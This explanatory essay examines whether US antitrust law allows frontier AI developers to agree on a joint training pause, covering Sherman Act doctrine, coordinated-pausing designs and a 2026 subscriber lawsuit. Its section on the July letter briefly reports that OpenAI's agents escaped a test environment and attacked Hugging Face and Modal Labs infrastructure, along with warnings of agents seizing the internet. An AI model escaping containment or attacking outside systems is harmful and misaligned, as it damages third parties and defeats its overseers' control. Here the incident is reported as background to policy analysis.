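# Antitrust exemptions and government-approved agreements as a route to a binding AI pause

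## Why a joint pause runs into antitrust law, and what an exemption changes

An AI pause is a halt, delay or cap on the training, internal use or release of artificial intelligence models. Most proposals concern the frontier developers, the handful of companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them) that train models at or near the most capable level available. These companies compete with one another, so pausing together would require a pause agreement, which is a commitment between competitors to pause under stated conditions. Antitrust law, called competition law in most countries outside the United States, subjects many agreements between competitors to scrutiny and makes some of them crimes. An antitrust exemption is a statutory rule that takes stated conduct outside that law, wholly or in part. Often it protects only a government-approved agreement, meaning one that a public authority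 has authorised under a statute.

The subject drew attention beyond specialists in 2026, when heads of the leading companies began to call for a slowdown, which they called "pacing". In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an antitrust waiver so that rival developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development, as Miller (2026) reported in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. By 21 September, a lawsuit was accusing four companies of having already agreed to such limits, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

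### The trouble with pausing alone

A company may lawfully pause on its own, but competition from rivals discourages it from doing so. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites Anthropic's June 2026 assessment that a pause by one company would change who is in front without producing the wider deliberation that Anthropic thinks is missing. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition that summer on the same premise, and Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

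A table shows the dilemma for two firms, A and B. Each cell gives the value of an outcome to A, then to B. The numbers are invented and represent everything each firm cares about, including its own safety.

| | Firm B pauses | Firm B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Firm A carries on | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing too and 4 by carrying on, since it then pulls ahead. If B carries on, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by carrying on. A therefore does better by carrying on whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both carry on and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both paused.

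In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, called on all AI developers to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the call, but no developer paused, according to Felstead. Companies have since slowed down on their own, but briefly and on terms they set themselves. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay substantial in a field where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

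The 15.9% rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of the announcement is weak evidence that the fear of pausing alone is overdone. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that MSCI added the shares to its global indexes at the end of that trading day, so funds tracking those indexes had to buy them whatever they thought of the delay. It adds that Anthropic had released new models three weeks earlier, so the delay put little of its revenue at risk. The newsletter also quotes Anthropic's share prospectus, in which the company warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". This warning probably deserves more weight than the share price, because companies face legal liability for false statements in a prospectus.

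The table assumes that each firm would most like to be the only one still racing, which is open to dispute. A developer that is truly afraid of the technology might put the joint pause at 4 and racing alone at 3. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each firm would gladly pause if it were confident that the other would, but the firms lack that confidence. Anthropic's June statement seems to describe this situation, since the company expected that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The difference from a prisoner's dilemma matters because in an assurance game, permission to meet, talk and inspect one another might be nearly enough to bring about a pause. Public statements cannot show which game the companies are in, since a firm that planned to cheat would make the same ones.

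### What the Sherman Act forbids

In either game the firms have to deal with each other, and at that point antitrust law applies. The main American statute is the *Sherman Act* of 1890, and its Section 1 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Because nearly every contract restrains somebody, courts have long read this as a ban on unreasonable restraints only.

A plaintiff therefore has to show an agreement and then an unreasonable restraint. The agreement does not have to be written, because courts can infer one from conduct. But section 1 does not apply to a company that slows down by its own decision, even if it hopes others will follow. The Act also covers trade with foreign nations, and it applies to conduct abroad that has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on American commerce, so signing a pause agreement in another country would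 not by itself avoid the Act.

A horizontal agreement is one between companies that compete at the same level of a market, such as two model developers. (An agreement between a developer and its chip supplier is vertical, and courts are more lenient with those.) Courts judge horizontal agreements by one of two standards. Under the per se rule, a court condemns the agreement without hearing any justification for it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, applies this rule to price fixing, bid rigging and market division. The rule also covers agreements to limit output. Felstead quotes *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football, in which the Supreme Court explained that courts ordinarily condemn price fixing and output limits between competitors outright because such agreements are so likely to harm competition. A pause agreement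 is on its face an agreement to limit output.

The Court judged the football colleges under the rule of reason instead of the per se rule, because a sports league cannot exist without some agreement among its members. The rule of reason weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. According to the FTC, the inquiry considers the nature of the agreement, the harm that could arise from it, and whether it is reasonably necessary to achieve "procompetitive benefits".

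Under the rule of reason, lower prices count as a benefit, and so does a product that neither firm could have made alone, but public safety by itself may not. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (quoted in Felstead). Specialists disagree about how far the ruling goes. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about an AI slowdown. One thought the case arguably forbids any trade-off between safety and competition, while others thought the ordinary rule of reason could handle genuine safety cooperation.

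The standard a court applies often depends on whether it sees the restraint as ancillary or naked. An ancillary restraint is a limit on competition that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. If two developers build a shared laboratory that tests models for dangerous abilities, and agree that neither will release a model while the laboratory is testing it, the limit serves the laboratory, and a court might well weigh it under the rule of reason. If the same two developers have no laboratory and simply agree to stop training for a year, the limit is their whole agreement, which makes it a naked restraint. Calling an agreement a joint project is not enough to protect it. Epstein Becker Green's *Antitrust Byte*, a law firm's note on the federal guidelines of 2000, explains that courts may condemn a restraint that the project does not reasonably need, however small the firms'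 share of the market. The agencies have since withdrawn those guidelines, but the doctrine comes from the courts and still applies.

### Who can sue, and for what

The Justice Department can bring criminal charges. The statutory maximum fine is $100 million for a corporation and $1 million for an individual, who may also go to prison for up to ten years. *A Primer On Antitrust Law Fundamentals* mentions an alternative maximum of twice the gain or loss from the offence, which could be much larger for companies of this size. According to the Justice Department's *Antitrust Statutes*, prosecutors reserve criminal cases for naked or per se unlawful restraints among competitors. A bare agreement to stop work is likely to fall into that category, so this policy is less reassuring for a pause than for most safety projects. The department can also ask a civil court for an injunction that ends the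 agreement.

The FTC challenges unreasonable horizontal restraints as well, through civil proceedings only.

A deal with the federal government does not bind state attorneys general. Most states have their own antitrust statutes, as the FTC's *The Antitrust Laws* notes, and states can also sue under the federal ones, where they count as private parties. Felstead stresses that a decision by the federal agencies not to act does not restrain a state.

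Private plaintiffs, meaning customers or other businesses that the agreement has injured, can also sue. A subscriber might claim that she paid the same monthly price for a model that didn't improve because its maker and its rivals had agreed to pause. Such plaintiffs can recover three times their loss, plus attorneys' fees, and can ask for a court order against the agreement. According to FindLaw's *Executive Summary Of The Antitrust Laws*, the threat of triple damages often deters companies more than the criminal penalties do. The damages could be especially large for an AI developer, since a class action could combine the claims of millions of subscribers. Even if a friendly administration chose not to enforce antitrust law against the pause, developers would still be exposed to these private suits.

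### Forms of protection, from weakest to strongest

Agency guidance is the weakest form of protection. The Justice Department and the FTC publish a statement of what they consider lawful, as they did in 2014 for sharing information about cyber threats, or answer a particular company's question by letter. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that guidance governs only how the agencies use their own discretion, although judges in private and state cases may find it persuasive. The agencies can also withdraw it. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) complains that the Biden administration's withdrawal of the 2000 guidelines eliminated the "safety zones" that collaborating competitors had relied on.

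A statute that reduces damages gives more protection. The plaintiff can still sue and win, but collects the actual loss instead of three times the loss. Congress has done this for research ventures that notify the government of their existence. For a company considering a pause, this would reduce possibly ruinous damages to a large sum, but it would not settle whether the pause was legal.

An affirmative defence lets a company avoid liability entirely, but a plaintiff can still sue, and the company must then plead and prove that its conduct was protected. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industrial mobilisation, provides this kind of defence. Because the company bears the burden of proof, it learns whether it was protected only after paying for a lawsuit, and it may lose the defence if it missed a formality.

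Full immunity exempts the conduct from antitrust law, so a judge can dismiss a case early. Ocean shipping lines have had nearly full immunity for agreements they file with a federal regulator. Even with full immunity, the parties may have to argue about whether a particular act fell within the agreement. If the federal immunity doesn't address state antitrust law, they may also have to argue about whether states can still sue.

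Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted preferred guidance to legislation by Congress. They argued that statutes become outdated and that lobbies shape them. These are good reasons to rely on guidance for ordinary safety cooperation, such as sharing test results. They carry less weight for a pause, because the danger there is private and state lawsuits, which guidance cannot stop.

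### Permission and duty

All these forms of protection reduce the legal cost of agreeing. Under present law, two firms that sign a pause agreement each take on an expected legal cost, *L*, which lowers their payoff from pausing together from 3 to 3 − *L* in the payoff table. If *L* is greater than 1, each does worse than the 2 it would have had from racing, and a careful general counsel advises against signing. An exemption brings *L* down towards zero and the payoff back up towards 3. But a firm that carries on while its partner pauses still gets 4, a gain of 1, and only a penalty larger than that gain would change its choice. If the firms are in an assurance game, removing *L* may be enough, provided that each can check on the other.

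Suppose two developers sign a government-approved agreement in January not to begin training any model above a certain size before December, and in June one of them starts training a model above that size. The authority can withdraw its approval, but this has little effect on the defector, because a company acting alone doesn't need an exemption from a law against conspiracies. The other developer can protest or start training too. Neither it nor the authority can use the exemption to make the defector stop, because the exemption permitted the agreement without requiring either company to keep it.

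The obligation has to come from somewhere else, most obviously a contract. Here an exemption does help, because courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that violate antitrust law. Without one, a company that sued its partner for breaking the agreement would probably lose at the outset. Even with an exemption, the agreement must commit the two companies to pause, not just state their intention to do so.

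The other source is public law. Felstead says that if a statute obliged developers to stop when their models crossed specified capability thresholds, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because companies that obey a legal mandate are not conspiring. He calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. Amodei also leaned toward regulation in September 2026, arguing that regulating all American frontier companies is the most effective method of pacing because it covers those "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes that passage in order to attack it. He and his critics agree that a rule reaches companies that a voluntary agreement would miss.

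Some hybrid arrangements fall between a bare permission and a statutory duty. In these, a public authority approves an agreement and attaches conditions to it. Three tests help to compare them. The first is enforcement against signatories, meaning who can compel a company that has joined the pause to keep to it, and what penalty it faces for a breach. The second is reach beyond signatories, to developers at home and abroad that never joined. Axios reports that American developers and policymakers already fear that a one-sided slowdown would cede the frontier to China. The third is resistance to misuse, the test antitrust lawyers insist on most. One of the Chamber's experts recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". A joint pause would also let the leading companies go on selling their existing models without the expense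 of building better ones, so an approving authority needs some way to tell whether their safety case is honest or motivated by profit.

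## A private pause agreement judged under existing US law

Proposals for a joint pause are older than the 2026 debate. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), the AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out a scheme in which the results of safety tests decide when developers stop. They described four versions of it, from a custom that binds nobody to a legal duty. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, judged each version under section 1 of the Sherman Act. The scheme has five steps:

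1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as an ability to break into computer systems unaided.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops work on similar models and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on their own similar models.
4. Developers investigate the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
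5. Developers resume work only when they have met certain safety thresholds.

Most of the legal difficulty comes from the third step, in which company B stops because company A's model failed, although B's own model may have passed every test. In the second step, a company stops because of a fault in its own product, much as a carmaker would halt a production line after finding faulty brakes.

### Pausing under public pressure

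In the first version, voluntary pausing, developers promise nothing. If one of them pauses after a failed test, the others face public pressure to do the same, but each decides for itself. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so companies that behave alike without agreeing to (lawyers call this parallel conduct) do not violate it, even if five of them stop within a week and an outsider might suspect a deal.

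In the leading case, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers complained that the regional telephone companies had stayed out of one another's territories when they could have competed there. The Supreme Court threw the case out because each company might have stayed out for its own business reasons, and the customers had offered no facts that pointed to an agreement. Judge Richard Posner wrote in a 2015 case about text-message prices that a firm may lawfully raise its price "counting on its competitors to do likewise", as quoted by the law firm Duane Morris. A developer may presumably also pause in the hope that its competitors will. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that even the subscribers now suing the four AI companies accept that each company may decide on its own to slow down.

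Parallel pausing still carries some risk. Courts deciding whether to infer an agreement look, among other things, for conduct that would make no sense for a company acting alone. If pausing alone hurts a developer as much as the payoff table in the previous section assumes, a plaintiff can argue that no developer would have paused without an assurance from the rest. Each developer therefore needs its own reason to pause. OpenAI had an obvious reason in July 2026, when hundreds of its AI agents attacked infrastructure belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training, as the law firm Holland & Knight recounts. A rival that had suffered no such incident would find its own pause harder to explain.

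The notice in step three also carries legal risk, because Posner's rule covers firms that act "without any communication with" their rivals "on the subject", and a notice to rivals is a communication. A bare technical warning ("models trained this way can do the following") is probably safe. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns, although Mondaq cautions that their statement does not necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate on the pace of development or the timing of releases. It would be far riskier for a developer to add that it will hold its next model until March and hopes others will do the same. The FTC has brought cases against companies for inviting a rival to collude, even where the rival ignored the invitation, because section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition,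 does not require an agreement.

OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, shows how easily a voluntary pause can become an agreement. In it, the company commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work) before OpenAI does. Felstead points out that a company can stop competing by itself, but the rival would presumably have to consent to the assistance. OpenAI says it would work out the details "in case-by-case agreements", which a court could then examine.

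### A contract to pause

In the second version, developers sign a contract in which each promises to hire a third party to test its models, to notify the others of any failure, and to pause certain research and development until models meet the safety thresholds. The contract is clearly an agreement, so the only question is which standard a court would apply. Felstead sees a considerable risk that it would be the per se rule, because the parties would be agreeing to curtail the research, development and supply of models.

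Developers would also run that risk from the day they signed. According to the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors, which Felstead quotes, the agreement itself is the offence, and the government does not have to prove that anyone acted on it. They could therefore break the law by signing a pause contract, even if no model ever failed a test.

Signatories would try to avoid the per se rule by arguing that the arrangement is new. In the college football case, the Supreme Court recognised that a lack of judicial experience with a type of arrangement can be a reason not to condemn it outright, and American courts have no experience of pauses triggered by safety tests. But in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), a case about doctors who had agreed on maximum fees, the Court refused to justify the per se rule again for each industry. Developers would therefore have to show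 that a test-triggered pause is a different kind of agreement from an ordinary limit on output, not just that AI is unlike other industries. Their argument would be stronger the more the pause depended on tests rather than dates.

In his 2026 article, Felstead identifies a deeper problem. The features that would make a pause effective are also the ones that establish the existence and terms of an agreement between competitors. He lists four, and each would help a plaintiff in its own way:

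| Feature | Why the pause needs it | What a plaintiff could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Each developer must be able to expect the others to stop | Show that the developers had a common plan |
| Notice | Developers must learn that a model has failed | Produce messages between rivals about when to stop work |
| Verification | Each developer must know that the others really stopped | Show that rivals monitored one another's unreleased projects |
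| Penalties | A defector must lose more than it gains | Show that rivals enforced the limit on one another |

The overlap arises because members of a price cartel have the same temptation to defect, so the cartel also has to detect and punish cheating. Judges and prosecutors have spent more than a century learning to recognise the methods cartels use to do this.

Developers might respond by signing a short, vague pledge to slow down, with no verification or penalties. The pledge could still be illegal, and it would probably do little to stop anyone from cheating.

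### A shared auditor

The third version removes the contract between rivals. Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, which tests all the developers' frontier models. Each developer promises to pause if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that another developer's model has failed.

On paper, the only agreements here are vertical ones, between a customer and a supplier of testing services. Courts look past that form. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter of demands, which named all eight as recipients. The Supreme Court found an agreement among the distributors themselves. It was enough that each knew the plan called for joint action and went along with it. A developer that promised to stop whenever a rival's model failed would be in a similar position, since it would be unlikely to promise this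 unless it expected its rivals to do the same.

Felstead reaches much the same view without relying on that case. He thinks the cross-commitment may work like a coordinated restraint, because one firm's failed test suppresses another firm's output. But he considers this version more defensible than a direct contract. An independent auditor that applied objective tests, with no discretion, would give the developers at least an arguable claim to rule-of-reason treatment. It would also keep them from seeing one another's confidential plans, which would remove a common route to collusion.

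### Legal compulsion

In the fourth version, a statute or regulation requires developers to pause, which settles the antitrust question because obeying a legal mandate is not a conspiracy. Official encouragement does not have the same effect. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to support its price argued that federal officials had known of the programme. The Supreme Court said that officials' knowledge, or even tacit approval, could not have given the companies immunity, because Congress had specified how companies could obtain it. A president's public praise for a pause would likewise give its signatories no immunity.

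Developers may, however, campaign together for a legal duty to pause. Since the early 1960s the Supreme Court has held that the Sherman Act does not apply to joint efforts to persuade the government to pass a law, even a law that would restrict competition.

### Testing the safety justification

If a private pause came to trial, the developers would want to defend it on grounds of safety. Their argument has four premises:

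1. Competition pushes developers to build and release models before they know how to control them.
2. The harm that could result is enormous.
3. A joint pause would make that harm less likely.
4. A court may count the reduction in risk in the agreement's favour.

The developers could present serious evidence for the first two. The third is open to dispute, since a pause that leaves out capable rivals might only change who leads. But the defence is most likely to fail on the fourth, because the Supreme Court has twice rejected arguments of this form.

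In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure. The Court held that the rule of reason does not allow a defence based on the claim that competition itself is harmful. It explained that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and had assumed that competition improves every part of a bargain, including safety.

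This is awkward for the AI companies, because their case starts with the same argument the engineers made. The more candidly they describe a race that forces them to cut corners, the more closely their case resembles the engineers' losing one. The plaintiffs in the pending lawsuit have already cited a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

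*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) leaves even less room for the argument above. A group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor people accused of crimes agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in within weeks. The Court was willing to assume that the old fees had been unreasonably low, that higher fees had produced better legal representation, and that nothing but the boycott would have raised them any time soon. These assumptions match the argument's first three premises. The Court still ruled against the lawyers under the per se rule, because it did not think courts should judge the social value of price fixing.

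The lawyers wanted more money for themselves, whereas a pause might cost developers revenue, but the Court's reasoning did not depend on the lawyers' motives. The lawyers could have petitioned the city together, but they could not legally withhold their work together until it agreed. By the same logic, developers may jointly ask Congress for a mandatory pause, but they may not jointly stop training until Congress grants one.

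Both cases are decades old, but the Court relied on them in 2021 when it refused special treatment to college sports in *NCAA v. Alston*. It said that organisations with important social aims should take such requests to Congress.

One expert who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce gave two practical reasons for this line. The expert argued that antitrust agencies lack the expertise to weigh safety against lost competition, and that once one goal unrelated to competition can excuse a restraint, others will follow. The first reason seems especially strong for AI, because a judge would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, using evidence mostly from the defendants.

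Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward monitored, test-triggered pauses, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. The second reason helps the developers little, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The scale of the danger is a better distinction, and some judges might well hesitate to apply a rule about engineers' fees to a threat of mass death, but a company's lawyers could not count on that.

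### The case that a pause can be lawful

When Amodei asked for a waiver, some antitrust experts replied that existing doctrines already allow coordination to prevent catastrophic risk, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. David Lawrence, former policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, has offered two arguments in the developers' favor, according to Loupia (2026), *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*.

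Lawrence first argues that an agreement preventing a catastrophe can increase output in the long run, since a catastrophe would destroy production and trade. This avoids the problem in *Professional Engineers*, because the developers would be claiming a kind of benefit that antitrust law already recognises, rather than asking a judge to prefer safety to competition.

It is hard to prove that a pause would protect output by preventing a catastrophe. Much of the output that a catastrophe would destroy lies outside the market for AI models, and the Supreme Court said in 1972 that Congress must decide whether to sacrifice competition in one part of the economy for gains in another. The argument is stronger when the danger threatens the AI market itself. The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to cut back its development, so a safety agreement that prevented such incidents might plausibly increase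 the supply of models. But this is easier to show for an agreement on security practices than for an agreement to stop development.

His second argument, based on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, is that a pause might be a reasonably necessary part of joint safety work by developers. In PYMNTS's *Regulators Target the Fine Print Behind AI Power Plays*, Minna Naranjo of the law firm Morgan Lewis says the doctrine is useful to companies as a framework, "but not as the entire antitrust analysis".

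In a 1985 case, *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises*, two retailers planned to share a building, and each promised not to sell the other's main products there. An appeals court treated the promises as ancillary to the project because the retailers might not have gone ahead if either could have used the shared building to take the other's customers.

Developers could make a similar argument about step three of the coordinated pause. A company that reports a dangerous capability tells its rivals what their own models might soon be able to do. If rivals could use the warning to overtake the company while it fixed the problem, it would have a reason to keep quiet. A promise to pause would then make honest reporting possible, and reporting is the purpose of the joint project.

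This argument justifies only a pause that covers the reported capability and lasts until the repair is finished. A general halt to training would need a different justification.

AI companies can work together on safety without agreeing to any restraint, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and neither had to stop any of its own work.

### Agreements on quality

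Developers might also deny that a training pause limits output, since they would keep selling existing models to anyone who wanted them and might even sell more. But Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and former Justice Department antitrust official, has warned that agreements between competitors on quality are also a problem, Loupia reports. AI developers compete largely by releasing better models, so a pause would suspend the competition that matters most to their customers. European regulators used similar reasoning when they fined carmakers for agreeing not to compete on cleaner exhaust systems.

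### Which designs look defensible

The safest design is the shared-auditor version without the developers' commitments to one another. Each developer hires an evaluator, commits to pausing its own model if that model fails, and lets the evaluator publish the result. Each rival then decides for itself how to respond. Amodei's proposal to place independent evaluators inside each company is similar, and Holland & Knight note that it does not require competitors to coordinate. The drawback is that a rival whose own model has passed can continue, so the prisoner's dilemma remains.

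A joint testing project with a short hold on release, like the shared laboratory in the previous section, also looks defensible, provided the hold covers only the models under test and ends when the tests do. Common safety standards might also be defensible if each developer kept control of its own timetable. Holland & Knight contrast an agreement to slow development collectively with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research "while independently determining our development timelines". The second is much easier to defend, but it isn't a pause agreement.

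A halt until a fixed date looks indefensible without an exemption, and so does an agreed cap on the computing power each company may use for training. Neither is tied to a failed test or a joint project, so a court would probably treat either as a naked restraint. Hiring an auditor to police the cap would make it more effective but no more lawful.

Alaga and Schuett's shared auditor is the hardest arrangement to judge if it keeps its cross-commitments, under which each developer promises to stop after a rival's failure. Developers could improve its chances of being found lawful by fixing objective tests in advance, limiting each pause to models with the dangerous capability, and setting an early end date. But they could not follow Mondaq's advice to preserve independent decision-making, because each would have given up its own decision about whether to stop. A company that joined today would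 learn whether the scheme was lawful only after a subscriber or a state attorney general had sued.

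## The 2026 call to slow down, the lawsuit and the White House Accord

In September 2026, subscribers sued four AI developers whose executives and staff had publicly called for a slowdown over the previous two months. The companies had not announced any contract to pause, so the first question in the lawsuit is whether they agreed to anything. Arguments about per se rules or safety justifications come after that.

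### The July letter

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had carried out the Hugging Face attack, and that they had escaped a test environment and broken into a second company, Modal Labs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", Axios reports. He later said on a podcast that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to adapt to new capabilities.

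A week later, employees of rival developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and soon passed 1,200. Senior signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

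The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They were worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, also reads the letter as a request to prepare for later coordination.

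The letter carried little antitrust risk, because competitors may petition the government together. According to the experts Nolan consulted, the laboratories wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. This request differed from an antitrust exemption, which would not do either of those things.

The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged all frontier laboratories to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, in a letter of 4 September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). Developers that did so would have had no protection from federal antitrust law, because encouragement from officials does not confer immunity.

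### Amodei's request and the replies

Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He warned that within perhaps half a year, large groups of AI agents beyond human control might seize the internet, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. He proposed three steps, which Holland & Knight summarise:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its systems, much like that of an employee. Amodei compared them to the federal supervisors who work inside large banks.
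2. Frontier companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to development.
3. Coordination extends to non-democratic governments, with international inspections to verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step, but the second raises antitrust problems. One version would set capability checkpoints, so that a model able to break into software on its own at a certain success rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before its developer could train it further or release it. Companies might also limit the computing power they use for training, how they structure training runs, or their use of AI to improve AI. Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, which a footnote described as "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions".

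He also made a more modest request. The government would not have to join the companies' talks, he wrote, but it would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as the Associated Press (AP) reports. If the companies met under such a waiver and agreed on a cap on training, the waiver might protect the meeting, but it would not cover the cap, which would be a separate agreement.

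An agency also cannot issue a waiver on request. According to Mondaq, agencies can explain how they understand an existing exemption but cannot create a new one. Any waiver would therefore have to rest on a statute, either one Congress has already passed or a new one.

Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day. Miller describes them as backing "variations" of the proposal, so they may not all have had the same slowdown in mind. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not join them, although his chief scientist had signed the July letter. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said a few days later that companies must pause unsafe products until they know how to control them, which each company could do without involving its rivals.

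Altman appeared to disagree with Amodei about the law. He welcomed the idea of a federal framework, but said that OpenAI did not need "to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work on giving the public confidence. They may disagree less than it seems, because OpenAI had just promised to admit independent evaluators, which requires no exemption. Altman's statement leaves open whether rivals could lawfully agree on a training cap without one.

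### The subscribers' lawsuit

The subscribers filed their complaint on 18 September in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The four named plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent a nationwide class of paying users. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, they are in Florida and California. The defendants are Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, the four companies whose leaders wrote or endorsed the September proposals, but not Meta.

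The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed their progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce". They say most of the coordination took place on 12 September but trace its beginnings to the July letter. They claim that a collective slowdown harms them by making their paid subscriptions less valuable.

The plaintiffs object to competitors who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to the complaint, as quoted by CBS News. They do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their position closely follows the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case. They also don't deny that AI is dangerous. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said it "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety.

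None of the four companies commented when the suit became public. SpaceXAI has since drawn coverage for a procedural defence, in which it asked to separate itself from the case and tried to invoke arbitration. Koenig (2026) reports in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that the subscribers opposed both moves in October.

Many consumer contracts require customers to take disputes individually to arbitration, a private substitute for a court. Few subscribers would bother to arbitrate over part of a monthly fee, so a company that could enforce this requirement would escape most of the financial risk of a class action.

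On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case. This was the latest ruling to attract coverage by the start of December. The court had apparently not yet decided whether the subscribers could sue as a class, or whether the companies had made any agreement.

The subscribers also have to show that the alleged agreement harmed them. They sued six days after Amodei's essay, too soon for a slowdown to have delayed a model they would otherwise have been using. Anthropic's postponement of pretraining in November might help them, but Anthropic can say it made that decision alone. An injunction would be easier to justify than damages, because federal law lets private plaintiffs seek one against threatened harm.

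On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits brought a suit with the opposite aim, asking a court in San Francisco to bar OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. If they won, the five rivals would have to stop at the same time without having agreed on anything, which would mostly remove the antitrust problem. A settlement would carry more antitrust risk, since rivals who negotiated its terms together could again be accused of agreeing to limit output.

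### Whether public support can be an agreement

Much of the subscribers' case depends on the word "agree", which can mean sharing an opinion or committing to act. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements to act, and in *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984) the Supreme Court required evidence of "a conscious commitment to a common scheme".

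However, companies that communicate in public can still break antitrust law. In 1990 the federal appeals court for the western states, whose decisions bind the California judge, held that a jury could infer an agreement partly from oil companies' public announcements of price changes. It reasoned that the announcements might have helped the companies settle on a common price. The subscribers' position would be similar if the posts of 12 September had told rivals what each company would do provided the others did the same.

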